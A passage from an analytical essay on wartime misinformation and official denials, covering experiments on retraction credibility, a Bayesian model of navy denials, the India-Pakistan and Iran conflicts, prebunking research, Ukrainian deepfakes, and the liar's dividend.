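In their own first experiment, 53 Australian students read short news reports, such as one about dead fish in a river that a mining company had supposedly polluted. Near the end of most reports, a named person denied the claim. The researchers varied who denied it, for example a biologist at the water department or an employee of the mine, based on other volunteers' earlier ratings of each source. After a ten-minute break, the students answered questions about each report, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 10 for reliance on the claim.

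| Who retracted the claim | Reliance on the claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.31 |
| Low expertise, low trustworthiness | 5.04 |
| High expertise, low trustworthiness | 5.19 |
| Low expertise, high trustworthiness | 4.37 |
| High expertise, high trustworthiness | 4.33 |

Only retractions from trustworthy sources consistently reduced people's reliance on false information. Retractions from expert sources with low trustworthiness left that reliance almost as high as it was with no retraction. Most outsiders see a navy that denies a hit on its own ship as this kind of source.

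A second experiment, with 68 students, did not repeat the result. This one included a group that never saw the claim, which scored 3.13. Students who saw the claim without a retraction scored 4.93, those who read a retraction from a trustworthy source 5.24, and those who read one from an untrustworthy source 5.88, so residual influence was above 100 per cent for both sources. Even the 23 students who gave the trustworthy retraction the highest possible credibility rating scored 4.83 on average, which leaves about 94 per cent of the claim's effect, though with so few people the true figure could be as low as a third. Ecker and Antonio suspect that asking students to rate the credibility of every message as they read made them unusually sceptical. The retractions were also denials with no supporting detail.

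Two small student samples gave different answers and are weak evidence, but larger studies also find that the source matters. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, found that a credible accuser strengthened a retracted claim about as much as a credible retractor weakened it. They also argue that it is rational to keep using a retracted claim when the retractor is less credible than the accuser. Their sources were journalists and bloggers, who differ in both expertise and trustworthiness, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, people who read a retraction from a source that was only expert or only trustworthy still believed the false claim more than the retraction. When the source was both, they believed the claim and the retraction about equally. Expertise may therefore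 help a source that people already trust.

An earlier study by Guillory and Geraci, described by Ecker and Antonio, suggests why trustworthiness matters most. Most participants thought a retraction had been issued to correct a mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up, and they relied more on the original claim. People who doubt a navy's denial usually question its honesty rather than its knowledge of where its ships are.

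An honest source can also be one-sided. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* treats *bias*, a skewed perspective, as separate from intent to deceive. If an allied government sincerely repeated the navy's account, foreign audiences could still discount it as biased.

The anonymous poster of a fake has an advantage. In a 2026 experiment, Hey and colleagues found that readers who knew nothing about an accuser's credibility took in the accusation about as fully as readers who knew it came from a credible journalist. The comparison was exploratory, but it fits earlier research on unknown sources. Viewers may therefore believe a clip from an unknown account, while judging the navy's denial by the navy's reputation.

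### The European Commission's name on a correction

The largest test of an official source is *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues at the European Commission and several universities. In October 2022 they recruited 5,228 people, about 1,300 each in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Each person read an article that made one of six false claims about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some read a warning about misleading techniques first, and others read a rebuttal afterwards. Half of these messages carried the Commission's name and half gave no source. A control group read only the article.

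All four kinds of message roughly halved the odds that people strongly agreed with the false claim. Naming the Commission made no significant difference to people's agreement with the claim, how credible they found the article, or their willingness to share it approvingly or critically, though they found the messages slightly more relevant and authentic when they carried the Commission's name.

The average combines opposite results for people with high and low trust in the European Union. A rebuttal with the Commission's name lowered the article's credibility more than an anonymous one did among people with high trust, but less among people with low trust. When each country was analysed separately, the pattern was clear only in Greece. The researchers advise great caution about the difference by trust because they measured trust after people had read the messages, and those who had read a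 rebuttal reported more trust than the control group.

If the split is real, it matters more in a war than in the experiment. The sample mixed people who trusted the EU with people who didn't, so their responses could offset each other. A navy's denial goes to two publics, and one may contain hardly anyone who trusts the navy. The Commission also had less at stake. Some participants may have thought it was pushing vaccines, but they had no reason to suspect it of hiding damage to a ship, as people might suspect a navy.

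### Denials by an authoritarian government

The closest experiments on governments with a reputation for hiding bad news come from China. For *A War of (Mis)Information* (2017), the political scientist Haifeng Huang showed Chinese internet users rumours that reflected badly on the government, then showed some of them a rebuttal. The rumours lowered trust in the government. Rebuttals reduced belief in the rumours but often did not restore that trust. Rebuttals worked better when they included solid, vivid evidence or came from public figures whom people considered independent.

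In *When "Fake News" Becomes Real* (2021), Huang and Chengli Wang studied government denials of true reports. The denials worked at first, but once participants learned that the reports were true, they believed the government's denials less on other subjects too. The surveys were done in peacetime and covered domestic matters, and patriotism might make people more forgiving of a false denial in a war. Lewandowsky and colleagues' finding about suspicious and unsuspicious people during the invasion of Iraq suggests that it would make some people more forgiving.

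### What a denial is worth

Doubt about a navy's denial can be quite reasonable, and a short calculation shows how reasonable. Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, used a model of this general kind, which combines a source's trustworthiness and expertise, to study endorsements by American politicians. The rule behind it is Bayes' theorem, under which a piece of evidence should change people's minds only to the extent that it is more likely if one story is true than if the other is:

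odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the ship was hit / chance of the evidence if it was not)

Suppose a viewer of the burning-carrier clip thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the ship was hit. Suppose also that the navy would deny a false report 99 per cent of the time and a real hit 90 per cent of the time, at least for the first few hours. A denial then multiplies the odds of a hit by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, and the viewer's belief in the hit falls from 50 per cent to about 48.

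Live footage of the intact ship is stronger evidence. Suppose the navy could show such footage 80 per cent of the time if the ship is unharmed, but only 5 per cent of the time if it was hit, perhaps by passing off a sister ship. The footage would then cut the odds of a hit to a sixteenth of what they were, and belief in the hit would drop to about 6 per cent.

| What the viewer sees | Chance if hit | Chance if unharmed | Belief in the hit afterwards |
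|---|---|---|---|
| Denial from a navy that hides nine hits in ten | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| Denial from a navy that hides three hits in ten | 30% | 99% | 23% |
| Live footage of the intact ship | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| The same footage, if the navy could often fake it | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| No live footage, though the viewer expected some | 95% | 20% | 83% |

The numbers are invented, and real viewers don't calculate probabilities, but for any plausible figures a denial is weak evidence and the navy still needs to issue one. Under the same assumptions, failing to deny the report would put belief in the hit at 91 per cent, because an unharmed navy would almost never keep quiet. An immediate bare denial therefore makes sense even if it convinces few people.

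People are more likely to believe a navy's corrections if it has a record of admitting losses. A correction from the navy that admits seven in ten hits lowers belief in the fabrication to 23 per cent, while the same words from its more secretive rival have little effect. But a navy has to build that record before the crisis, and each admission does it some harm at the time.

Footage of an intact ship persuades because it is hard to produce if the ship is burning. AI weakens this evidence because viewers must again trust the navy, which might have generated the pictures. Officials should therefore show something that outsiders can check, such as the ship beside an identifiable coastline, or a foreign reporter on deck who can choose where to point the camera. The pictures must also date from after the alleged strike. One that Central Command posted of the USS Abraham Lincoln was dated 28 February,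 the day before Iran claimed to have hit the ship, so it could not show whether the claim was true.

A drawback of offering such proof is that once viewers expect live footage, they hold its absence heavily against a navy that is only keeping the ship's position secret. The navy can reduce this suspicion by explaining its silence in advance. If viewers know that it never shows ships at sea for the first day, they can infer little from a missing video.

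### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, after gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. During the four days of fighting that followed, the official fact-checking accounts of India's Press Information Bureau and Pakistan's information ministry each labelled the other side's claims as fake.

Pakistan announced that it had shot down five Indian jets. Pictures of wreckage spread at once, and the Indian bureau correctly identified some as old, including one of a MiG-21 that had crashed in Punjab in 2021. India did not confirm any losses at first. On 31 May General Anil Chauhan, the chief of its armed forces, acknowledged at a conference in Singapore that India had lost aircraft, though he rejected Pakistan's count, which had risen to six by then.

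The bureau's checks were accurate but did almost nothing to answer the question people cared about most, which was whether Pakistan had shot down any Indian jets. Somebody would have posted old crash pictures, and India would have exposed them, whether or not it had. Because the evidence was equally likely in both cases, it should not have changed anyone's belief. Yet a reader who saw picture after picture marked "fake" could easily have concluded that India had lost no jets.

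Better evidence came from people on neither side. On 8 May two American officials told Reuters that Pakistani aircraft had shot down at least two Indian jets. The officials were anonymous, and Washington had interests in the region, but they had no obvious reason to invent an Indian loss. Someone who ignored both fact-checking accounts and waited a day for this report would have been closer to what General Chauhan later admitted.

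### What the Pentagon acknowledged in the Iran war

The Iran war of 2026 is a test of whether official statements can gradually lose their value without any one of them being an obvious lie. On 28 February, after the first Iranian retaliation, Central Command said, "Damage to U.S. installations was minimal and has not impacted operations." It had no reports of American casualties. This account covered only the opening hours and may have been fair.

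The picture later changed a great deal, and most of the correction came from others. In early May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, which found that Iranian attacks had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. In September serving soldiers anonymously sent reporters photographs of the damage, which appeared in CBS News' *New photos show widespread damage at U.S. positions* (2026). The same day, Peck's *Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of US military buildings, dozens of aircraft* (2026) reported a Pentagon watchdog's findings. At the end of October an Associated Press analysis, Reo, Magdy and Toropin's *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026), counted more than 115 damaging strikes on 26 sites up to August.

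On 15 November the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast its own investigation, which also covered the families of soldiers killed by a drone in Kuwait. Davis (2026), in *‘60 Minutes’ blows the lid off 'horrible' war damage*, reports that the investigation found at least 31 military and diplomatic sites hit in eight countries, hundreds of buildings damaged, and the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain destroyed. The totals differ because the reporters counted different things over different periods, but they all support the same conclusion.

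None of this makes the denial about the Lincoln false. But the same command had also called the damage to its bases minimal, and foreign viewers have since learned how much it left out. In the table, that moves a navy from the row where it hides three hits in ten towards the row where it hides nine, so its next true denial will be less convincing. A running public account of confirmed damage would have protected its credibility, but it would also have told Iran which missiles had landed. That is a serious military objection and probably the main reason nobody published one.

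Truthout reported that the Post used more than 100 high-resolution pictures released by Iranian state-affiliated agencies in its analysis, compared them with lower-resolution imagery from elsewhere, and found that none were manipulated. Few readers would have trusted those agencies on their word, but the pictures were good evidence because someone else could check them. American satellite companies restricted access to their images during the war at the government's request. Those limits may have kept targeting information from Iran, but they also removed the easiest way for outsiders to confirm American denials when they were true.

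### Warnings that Iranians doubted in June 2025

Distrust can do as much harm when the official statement is true. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report that some Iranians didn't believe strikes were killing civilians during the fighting of June 2025. After decades of false statements by their government, they assumed that the state was inflating the death toll until they saw the consequences for themselves.

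Iranians doubted Israel too. It told residents of parts of Tehran to leave before bombing, but the notices described the areas vaguely or wrongly, and some came in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages circulated alongside the real ones. Residents had no trusted source to tell them whether a message was a trick or a sign that bombs were coming.

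Alimardani and Rigot base this on their knowledge of the country, not on a survey, so we can't know how many people ignored a real warning. The consequences of a mistake also differ between a warning and a denial. Someone who thinks a notice is only 20 per cent likely to be genuine might still sensibly leave the building, since a wasted night is better than that risk of being bombed. Forged alerts weaken this caution, because people who have fled from several false ones may stay at home for the real one.

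Warnings that gave a precise place and time would have helped, since the first strike that matched one would have shown people that the warnings were real. A channel that residents already knew before the war would have been harder to forge. Hey and colleagues' result also supports using a familiar channel, because readers used a source's credibility only when they knew about it before they read the statement. Neither remedy works once the internet is off, and Iran's authorities had little reason to let Israel set up such a channel.

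### Third parties and the other side's public

Neutral observers, unlike a warring government, would damage their reputation by getting it wrong in either direction, but their analysis can take a long time. The Post's appeared almost ten weeks into the war and the Associated Press's after eight months. International bodies can be quicker when the accused party lets them inspect. On 23 October 2022 Russia's defence minister told several Western counterparts that Ukraine was planning to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, to inspect the places Russia had named. On 3 November the agency reported that its inspectors had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity at the three locations they visited.

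The invitation was evidence even before any inspector arrived, because a government that was really building such a device would have been much less likely to issue it. This suggests that a navy can, within the hour, offer a neutral news agency a seat on the next helicopter to the carrier. Viewers can draw conclusions from the offer before the reporters leave.

Third parties can only vouch for what they have examined. When Gaijin confirmed that a clip came from its game, that did not establish whether a ship had been hit. Open-source investigators can't establish that either without a recent image of the ship, and they depend on satellite companies that governments can pressure.

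Corrections are hardest to get to the other side's public, which may not see them at all. India had blocked more than a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels before the fighting began, including those of major broadcasters, and on 8 May X said the Indian government had ordered it to block access in India to over 8,000 accounts. That night Indian television channels reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi. The port was intact, as residents could see, but Indian viewers had lost access to many of the sources that could have shown them this.

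A correction that reaches people may still not convince them. For example, a viewer on the hostile side who starts out 90 per cent sure of the hit would still be 89 per cent sure after the secretive navy's denial. Live footage would bring this down to 36 per cent, or only to 82 per cent if the viewer thinks the navy could often fake it. The viewer would give far more weight to a statement from their own officials, who would normally want to claim the hit. This fits Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim. A government that wants to be believed across the front line may do best by getting its opponent to confirm the correction, but the opponent may see no reason to do so in the first hours of a crisis.

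## Warning people before a fake appears

A denial issued after a fake appears has to overcome what people think they have already seen. A navy that expects the enemy to circulate fake pictures of a burning carrier can warn people beforehand, while it has no damage to hide. Most research on such warnings draws on *inoculation theory*, which the American psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s.

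### A weakened dose

A traditional vaccine exposes the body to a virus too weak to cause illness, which prepares the immune system for the real one. McGuire thought a weakened argument could prepare people in a similar way. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains that this kind of inoculation often combines a warning that somebody will try to mislead you with an advance refutation of what they will tell you.

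A 2017 experiment by the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues compared a warning alone with a warning plus a refutation. Participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and some then read about a petition in which 31,000 scientists supposedly disputed it. Without a warning, the petition cancelled the first message's entire effect. About a third of the effect remained when people had first read a warning that some groups try to create an impression of disagreement. About two-thirds remained when they had also read a refutation, which mentioned that Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls were among the signatories. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review, reports that inoculation helped both Democrats and Republicans.

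The bare "false" tags that Brashier and colleagues showed before headlines warned people without refuting anything, which may be why they achieved so little.

A government facing a crisis can prebunk in more or less detail. It can warn of one expected fake, such as a video of its president surrendering, and explain why the video will be false. It can explain a technique of deception, such as reposting old footage with a new caption, so that people recognise examples nobody predicted. Or it can remind people that deepfakes exist, which forewarns them without refuting anything. In its 2025 consensus statement, the American Psychological Association calls inoculation against a single claim *issue-based* and inoculation against a method *technique-based*.

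### Better judgement or more suspicion

The broadest estimate comes from *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies. Inoculated people found misinformation less credible by 0.36 standard deviations, so the average inoculated person was more sceptical of it than about 64 per cent of uninoculated people. They also found true information more credible, by 0.20 standard deviations, which is good evidence that inoculation does more than make people suspicious of everything. But inoculation had no reliable effect on people's intention to share misinformation, so it may do little to slow a fake's spread.

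Some large trials found much smaller effects. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that an inoculation about accuracy made people better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action, but only by 0.11 standard deviations. It made practically no difference to how they judged true statements, or false ones that supported climate action.

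Technique-based inoculation has had one large test outside the laboratory. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos as YouTube advertisements about two manipulation techniques, emotional language and false choices between two options. People who saw one recognised the technique in a test question about 5 per cent more often than people who did not. The test question came within about a day, and the APA notes that few other field studies exist and that none has measured behaviour such as sharing. In the laboratory, *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* found that inoculation made people less willing to accept or share a propaganda video. However, the media literacy warning that Hameleers and colleagues tested had almost no effect against the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes.

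General warnings work least well. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos, one of them a deepfake. Without a warning, they were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who had watched only genuine videos. Of those told beforehand that at least one video was a deepfake, only 21.6 per cent picked out only the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video. Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning likewise made people doubt a genuine confession.

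The APA suggests that some of this suspicion may come from test design, since people become warier when a study contains more false items than true ones. Giving people feedback on their answers also reduces the suspicion. Feedback is easy to give in a training course but hard to give in a war, when nobody may know for days which clips were genuine.

Based on such studies, the APA recommends prebunking in its statement as the first line of defence. Two of the statement's seven authors, van der Linden and Roozenbeek, develop inoculation treatments. The recommendation isn't only theirs, since another author, Albarracín, works mostly on debunking. But it concerns health, where the same vaccine myths come back year after year and officials can prepare for them. Only some wartime fakes are as predictable.

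Even a weak warning can be worth issuing because people receive it before the fake appears. If a warning reaches half of the people who will later see the clip of the burning carrier, and makes the clip a fifth less effective on them, it removes 10 per cent of the clip's total effect. In the earlier model with a six-hour half-life, a much stronger label that appeared after 18 hours removed 8 per cent.

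### How quickly protection fades

The protection a warning gives has to last until the fake appears. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes a climate study in which inoculation still gave full protection after a week. But in the Slovak experiment on the war in Ukraine, refutations had no effect on people who read them two weeks before seeing the claims.

A warning's content and format probably affect how well it works. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, found that texts and videos could protect people for a month, while games lost their effect sooner. In an earlier experiment with a 15-minute game, protection had worn off after two months, but it remained intact for three months when the researchers tested people repeatedly. The tests seem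 to have refreshed people's memory, which suggests that a government should repeat a warning every few weeks. Guigon, Geay and Charpentier (2026), in *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration*, add that even a remembered warning loses value as misinformation tactics change.

If being corrected taught people a general skill, each exposed fake would prepare them for the next. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this with 67 people over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each headline with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the right answer, then judged the headline again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

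The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. People had become worse at spotting fakes, while their judgement of real news hardly changed. Their accuracy before using the chatbot in each session also fell by 6.8 points over the month, but that could be chance.

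The experiment had no group that never used the chatbot, so some of the decline may reflect boredom or tiredness. Only the lack of improvement is reasonably clear. The 21-point gain is also a best case, because the researchers had removed the six of 55 news items that their system misjudged. Nobody could remove such errors in advance when a chatbot is judging an hour-old war video.

People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes unaided, while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. This hints at a better way to teach, but it is a correlation across a few dozen people, and the chatbot may simply have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Guigon and colleagues propose training people to match their confidence to the evidence, which has improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasters. This could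 help someone who must decide whether a clip is 55 or 95 per cent likely to be real, but nobody has yet shown that it works against misinformation.

### The staged video of February 2022

Governments have tried prebunking in a real crisis, most visibly around the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On 3 February 2022, American officials said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading. John Kirby, the Pentagon's press secretary, said the graphic propaganda video would include corpses, actors playing mourners, and military equipment made to look Ukrainian or Western. Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, said the same day that this was one option Russia was considering and that Washington did not know whether Russia would choose it.

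Russia invaded 21 days later. By then, no video that closely matched Kirby's description had become public. The closest was the roadside bomb scene in Donetsk, which appeared 19 days after the announcement. The experts Bellingcat consulted said it had been staged with corpses.

The announcement may have made Moscow drop the film, but Moscow may never have settled on it, or the intelligence may have been wrong. The public record would look the same in each case. It also can't show whether the announcement made people more sceptical of the Donetsk scene, since nobody compared people who had heard the warning with similar people who had not. Investigators who already distrusted the separatists might have looked for planted bodies anyway.

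The warnings may have been meant to deny Russia a pretext, but it invaded anyway without a convincing one. The lack of a convincing pretext may still have affected how other governments responded, but they had many other reasons to blame Russia, including the troops they had watched gather at the border for months.

### President Zelensky's surrender

On 2 March 2022, a Ukrainian government communications centre warned that Russia might release a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky announcing a surrender. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Ukraine's military intelligence agency also released a video that month about the danger of such fakes.

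The fake appeared 14 days later, on 16 March. It was about a minute long and showed Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their weapons. Hackers placed it on a Ukrainian news website. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) reports that the message also ran in the text at the bottom of the screen during a Ukraine 24 broadcast.

Zelensky answered the same day with his own video. In it, he told Russian soldiers to lay down their arms and go home, Futurism reported. Ukraine's defence ministry also posted his reply, according to International Business Times' *Deepfake Video Shows Zelensky Asking Ukrainians To Surrender To Russia*. Facebook and YouTube removed the fake. Ukrainians ridiculed it, according to an account on MediaWell.

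The warning should not get credit for the failure of the fake Zelensky video, because the video was terrible. His head was too big for his body, which barely moved while he spoke. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that authenticates images, told The Daily Beast that the poor workmanship was puzzling. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, attributed the failure to an unconvincing fake and a president who could reply fast (Fortune, 2022). The Decoder cautioned against treating the episode as a sign of resilience, since a few more hours of work would have made the video much better.

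Zelensky was also unusually hard to impersonate. For three weeks, Ukrainians had watched him refuse to leave Kyiv, and the fake claimed he had fled. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings may work better when a deepfake contradicts what a well-known person has said or done, but they haven't tested this.

No survey compared Ukrainians who had heard the warning with those who had not, so we can't separate its effect from those of the video's poor quality, the quick reply and the president's fame. Residual influence would be meaningless here anyway, because the fake probably persuaded so few people that there was hardly any effect to reduce. DW's *The deepfakes in the disinformation war* describes another fake from the same period, in which Vladimir Putin appeared to announce peace. A survey asking people whether they had seen and believed each video might have given a rough comparison.

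### Fake lawmakers in August 2026

Four years later, the fakes were no longer limited to the president. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread AI-generated videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers who seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026).

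That is a small audience compared with the 900,000 views that Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* reports for an AI video from May 2026, which told Ukrainians that their soldiers were dying so that politicians could buy villas. Neither figure shows how many people believed what they saw, or whether any had been warned beforehand.

The lawmakers' videos are nevertheless harder to prebunk than Zelensky's. Few viewers know how a particular member of parliament speaks or what he thinks about negotiations, and his denial won't lead the evening news. After four years of war, a politician who favours talks is also more believable than a president who surrenders in the third week. Telegram removes less than Facebook or YouTube, so the clips could keep circulating.

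Deepfakes of lesser officials used to contain obvious mistakes. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, exposed an earlier one of Rostyslav Shurma, who had worked in the president's office. His face did not match his voice, and Russian phrases repeatedly appeared in his Ukrainian. A warning that taught people to look for such mistakes would now be of little use and might even lead them to trust a well-made fake. Teaching people the purpose of these videos, which is to make Ukrainians think that their leaders have given up, would be safer.

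### What officials can foresee

A warning about fake surrender speeches doesn't prepare people for fake footage of a military victory. In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Russian military units were using AI videos to fabricate the capture of Ukrainian towns, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). NewsGuard has debunked more than 450 false narratives about the war, according to its *Russia-Ukraine Disinformation Tracking Center*. No government could have warned people about each one separately, and people would have stopped reading the warnings if it had tried.

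Some fakes recur often enough to predict. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported in June that Russian propagandists had used AI-generated pictures to illustrate claims of Ukrainian atrocities in the Kursk region and Mariupol. The film Kirby described in 2022 would have needed corpses, actors and a set, while these pictures needed only an image generator. Officials can therefore expect an atrocity story in almost any war, even if they can't tell when it will come or what it will show.

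A government can also announce a rule that doesn't depend on predicting a particular fake. Since the Second World War, Sweden's civil-defence brochures have told households that any message saying resistance has ended is false. The rule applies whether the message appears to come from a president, a lawmaker or a general, however convincing the deepfake is, and it reveals no secrets. But if the government ever needed its forces to stop fighting, people would have good reason to ignore the order.

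Warnings about a specific plot are hard to support because they usually rest on intelligence. Officials who publish the evidence may expose the person or intercepted call that supplied it, and the other side can then close off that source. If they hold the evidence back, the public has only their word. At the State Department's briefing on 3 February 2022, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for proof of the planned video, and the spokesman, Ned Price, offered none beyond the declassified claim itself. Lee brought up the claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which had turned out to be false. Russian officials dismissed the claim about the video as an invention.

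The warning may also be wrong. Even a correct warning can look false if it makes the enemy abandon the fake, because nothing appears and sceptics can conclude that officials made the story up. Finer's statement that the video was one option acknowledged this uncertainty, but it also made the claim almost impossible to disprove. Washington recovered some credibility three weeks later, when Russia invaded as American officials had predicted. If a government's larger forecast fails, people will trust its next warning less.

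Some people will first hear of the rumour from the warning, and a headline may carry the prediction without the refutation. If a government tells its public that any footage of atrocities by its own troops will be fake, it also prepares them to dismiss evidence of a real one.

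## When officials call real evidence fake

People who expect fakes can still believe a fabricated clip or reject a genuine one. If they can't tell the two apart, a warning that only makes them more suspicious will lead them to believe fewer fakes but also to reject more genuine footage.

Suppose a viewer sees 100 clips of a war, 20 of them fake, can't tell which is which, and believes 80 per cent of them. That viewer believes 16 fakes and rejects 16 genuine clips, making 32 mistakes. If a warning lowers the share believed to 60 per cent, the viewer believes only 12 fakes but rejects 32 genuine clips, making 44 mistakes. This added suspicion reduces the total only when more than half of the clips are fake. The two mistakes may not be equally bad. A navy might accept the rejection of many genuine clips to stop one fake from provoking a strike, while a family trying to prove that a bombing happened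 would weigh the two mistakes differently.

### Warnings that cast doubt on real videos

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found this pattern in two experiments in 2020. Some participants saw a video with a warning above it that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. In the first experiment, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. About half of the 1,396 participants saw the real video and the rest saw a face-swapped version. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised belief that the video was a deepfake by 0.5 points among those who saw the fake and by 0.73 points among those who saw the real video.

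The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the clip would have surprised many of them. The warning raised the share who called it a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 per cent. It also reduced the share who agreed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

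Participants read the warning directly above the clip, so the experiments can't show how long the doubt lasts. Ternovski and colleagues also tested only one wording, which was rather alarming. Three years later, Clark and Lewandowsky used a generic warning that did not make people more likely to call a clip fake, though it did make them less sure that the speaker was guilty.

Knowing about deepfakes also seems to make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting one. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants who had already heard of deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd in a set of five videos. They were not reliably more likely to do so when one of the five was a deepfake.

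Labels on individual videos work much better, but people may misremember real videos as fake more often than the reverse. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* describes an experiment with real and fabricated videos of Joe Biden, all correctly labelled. Participants later recalled the source correctly for 93.8 per cent of the fabricated statements but only 84.2 per cent of the real ones. If the same happens in a war, people will be more likely to forget a fact-checker's confirmation that a clip is genuine than a finding that it is fake.

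Some training avoids the problem. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people recognise AI-generated images without lowering their trust in real ones. Other researchers had found that repeated training made people call more images fake, and they suspected the cause was a lack of real images in the training. Governments that teach the public about fakes should therefore show genuine footage too. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) also reports a benefit without added distrust. But in its tests with simulated readers, knowledge of common deception strategies made AI-written falsehoods more believable, and forgers can learn those strategies from the training material.

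Advice to look for visual flaws can also mislead, because real objects have flaws. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky decided he was AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Misspelled English is common on cheap textiles. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was real.

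### Politicians who cry "fake"

A *false denial* is a claim that genuine evidence is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage wrongdoers gain when convincing fakes make real recordings easier to dismiss. Officials can also sincerely mistake real evidence for fake. Police in Pennsylvania, relying on an officer's "naked eye", accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping, but video experts found no sign of manipulation.

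A false denial can be useful even if no one believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (2026) gives the example of a commander who answers a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. The claim can help the defence even if it doesn't persuade the judges. In a military crisis, a government that expects condemnation or retaliation may need people to doubt the evidence for only a day or two.

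The largest tests of the liar's dividend are in Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed more than 15,000 American adults real scandals in which four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Participants read a report of the remark or, in two experiments, some watched it on video. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation or that the video was a deepfake.

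In one version of the statement, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents. The table gives the gain in support, in standard deviations, compared with politicians who stayed silent.

| What the politician claimed | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.17 | No reliable gain |
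| Opponents are behind the story | 0.21 | No reliable gain in 2021, 0.14 in 2022 |

When the evidence is text, politicians can gain a meaningful amount of support by calling it fake. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of readers said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when the politician called the evidence fake. Supporters, independents and opponents all moved in the same direction.

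People's belief in the scandal changed less clearly. Earlier experiments in the series found no effect, but when the last one asked directly whether the politician had really made the remark, 44 per cent believed it after silence and about 36 per cent after a false denial. A single false denial did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Only one experiment tested a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim. The fact-check removed the gain, although the gain in that experiment was already small.

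Much of the advantage may come simply from denying the story. Politicians who falsely called a story misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologized, but only 0.06 more than those who simply denied it, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes, and the experiments don't clearly show that doing so now earns them more support.

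The result for video is reassuring but old. Schiff and colleagues point out that their comparison is slightly uneven, because a politician facing a video had to claim it was a deepfake, whereas one facing a written report only had to call it false. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes also fell, from 22 per cent in the first experiment to 8 per cent by November 2022. Convincing video generators reached the public after that.

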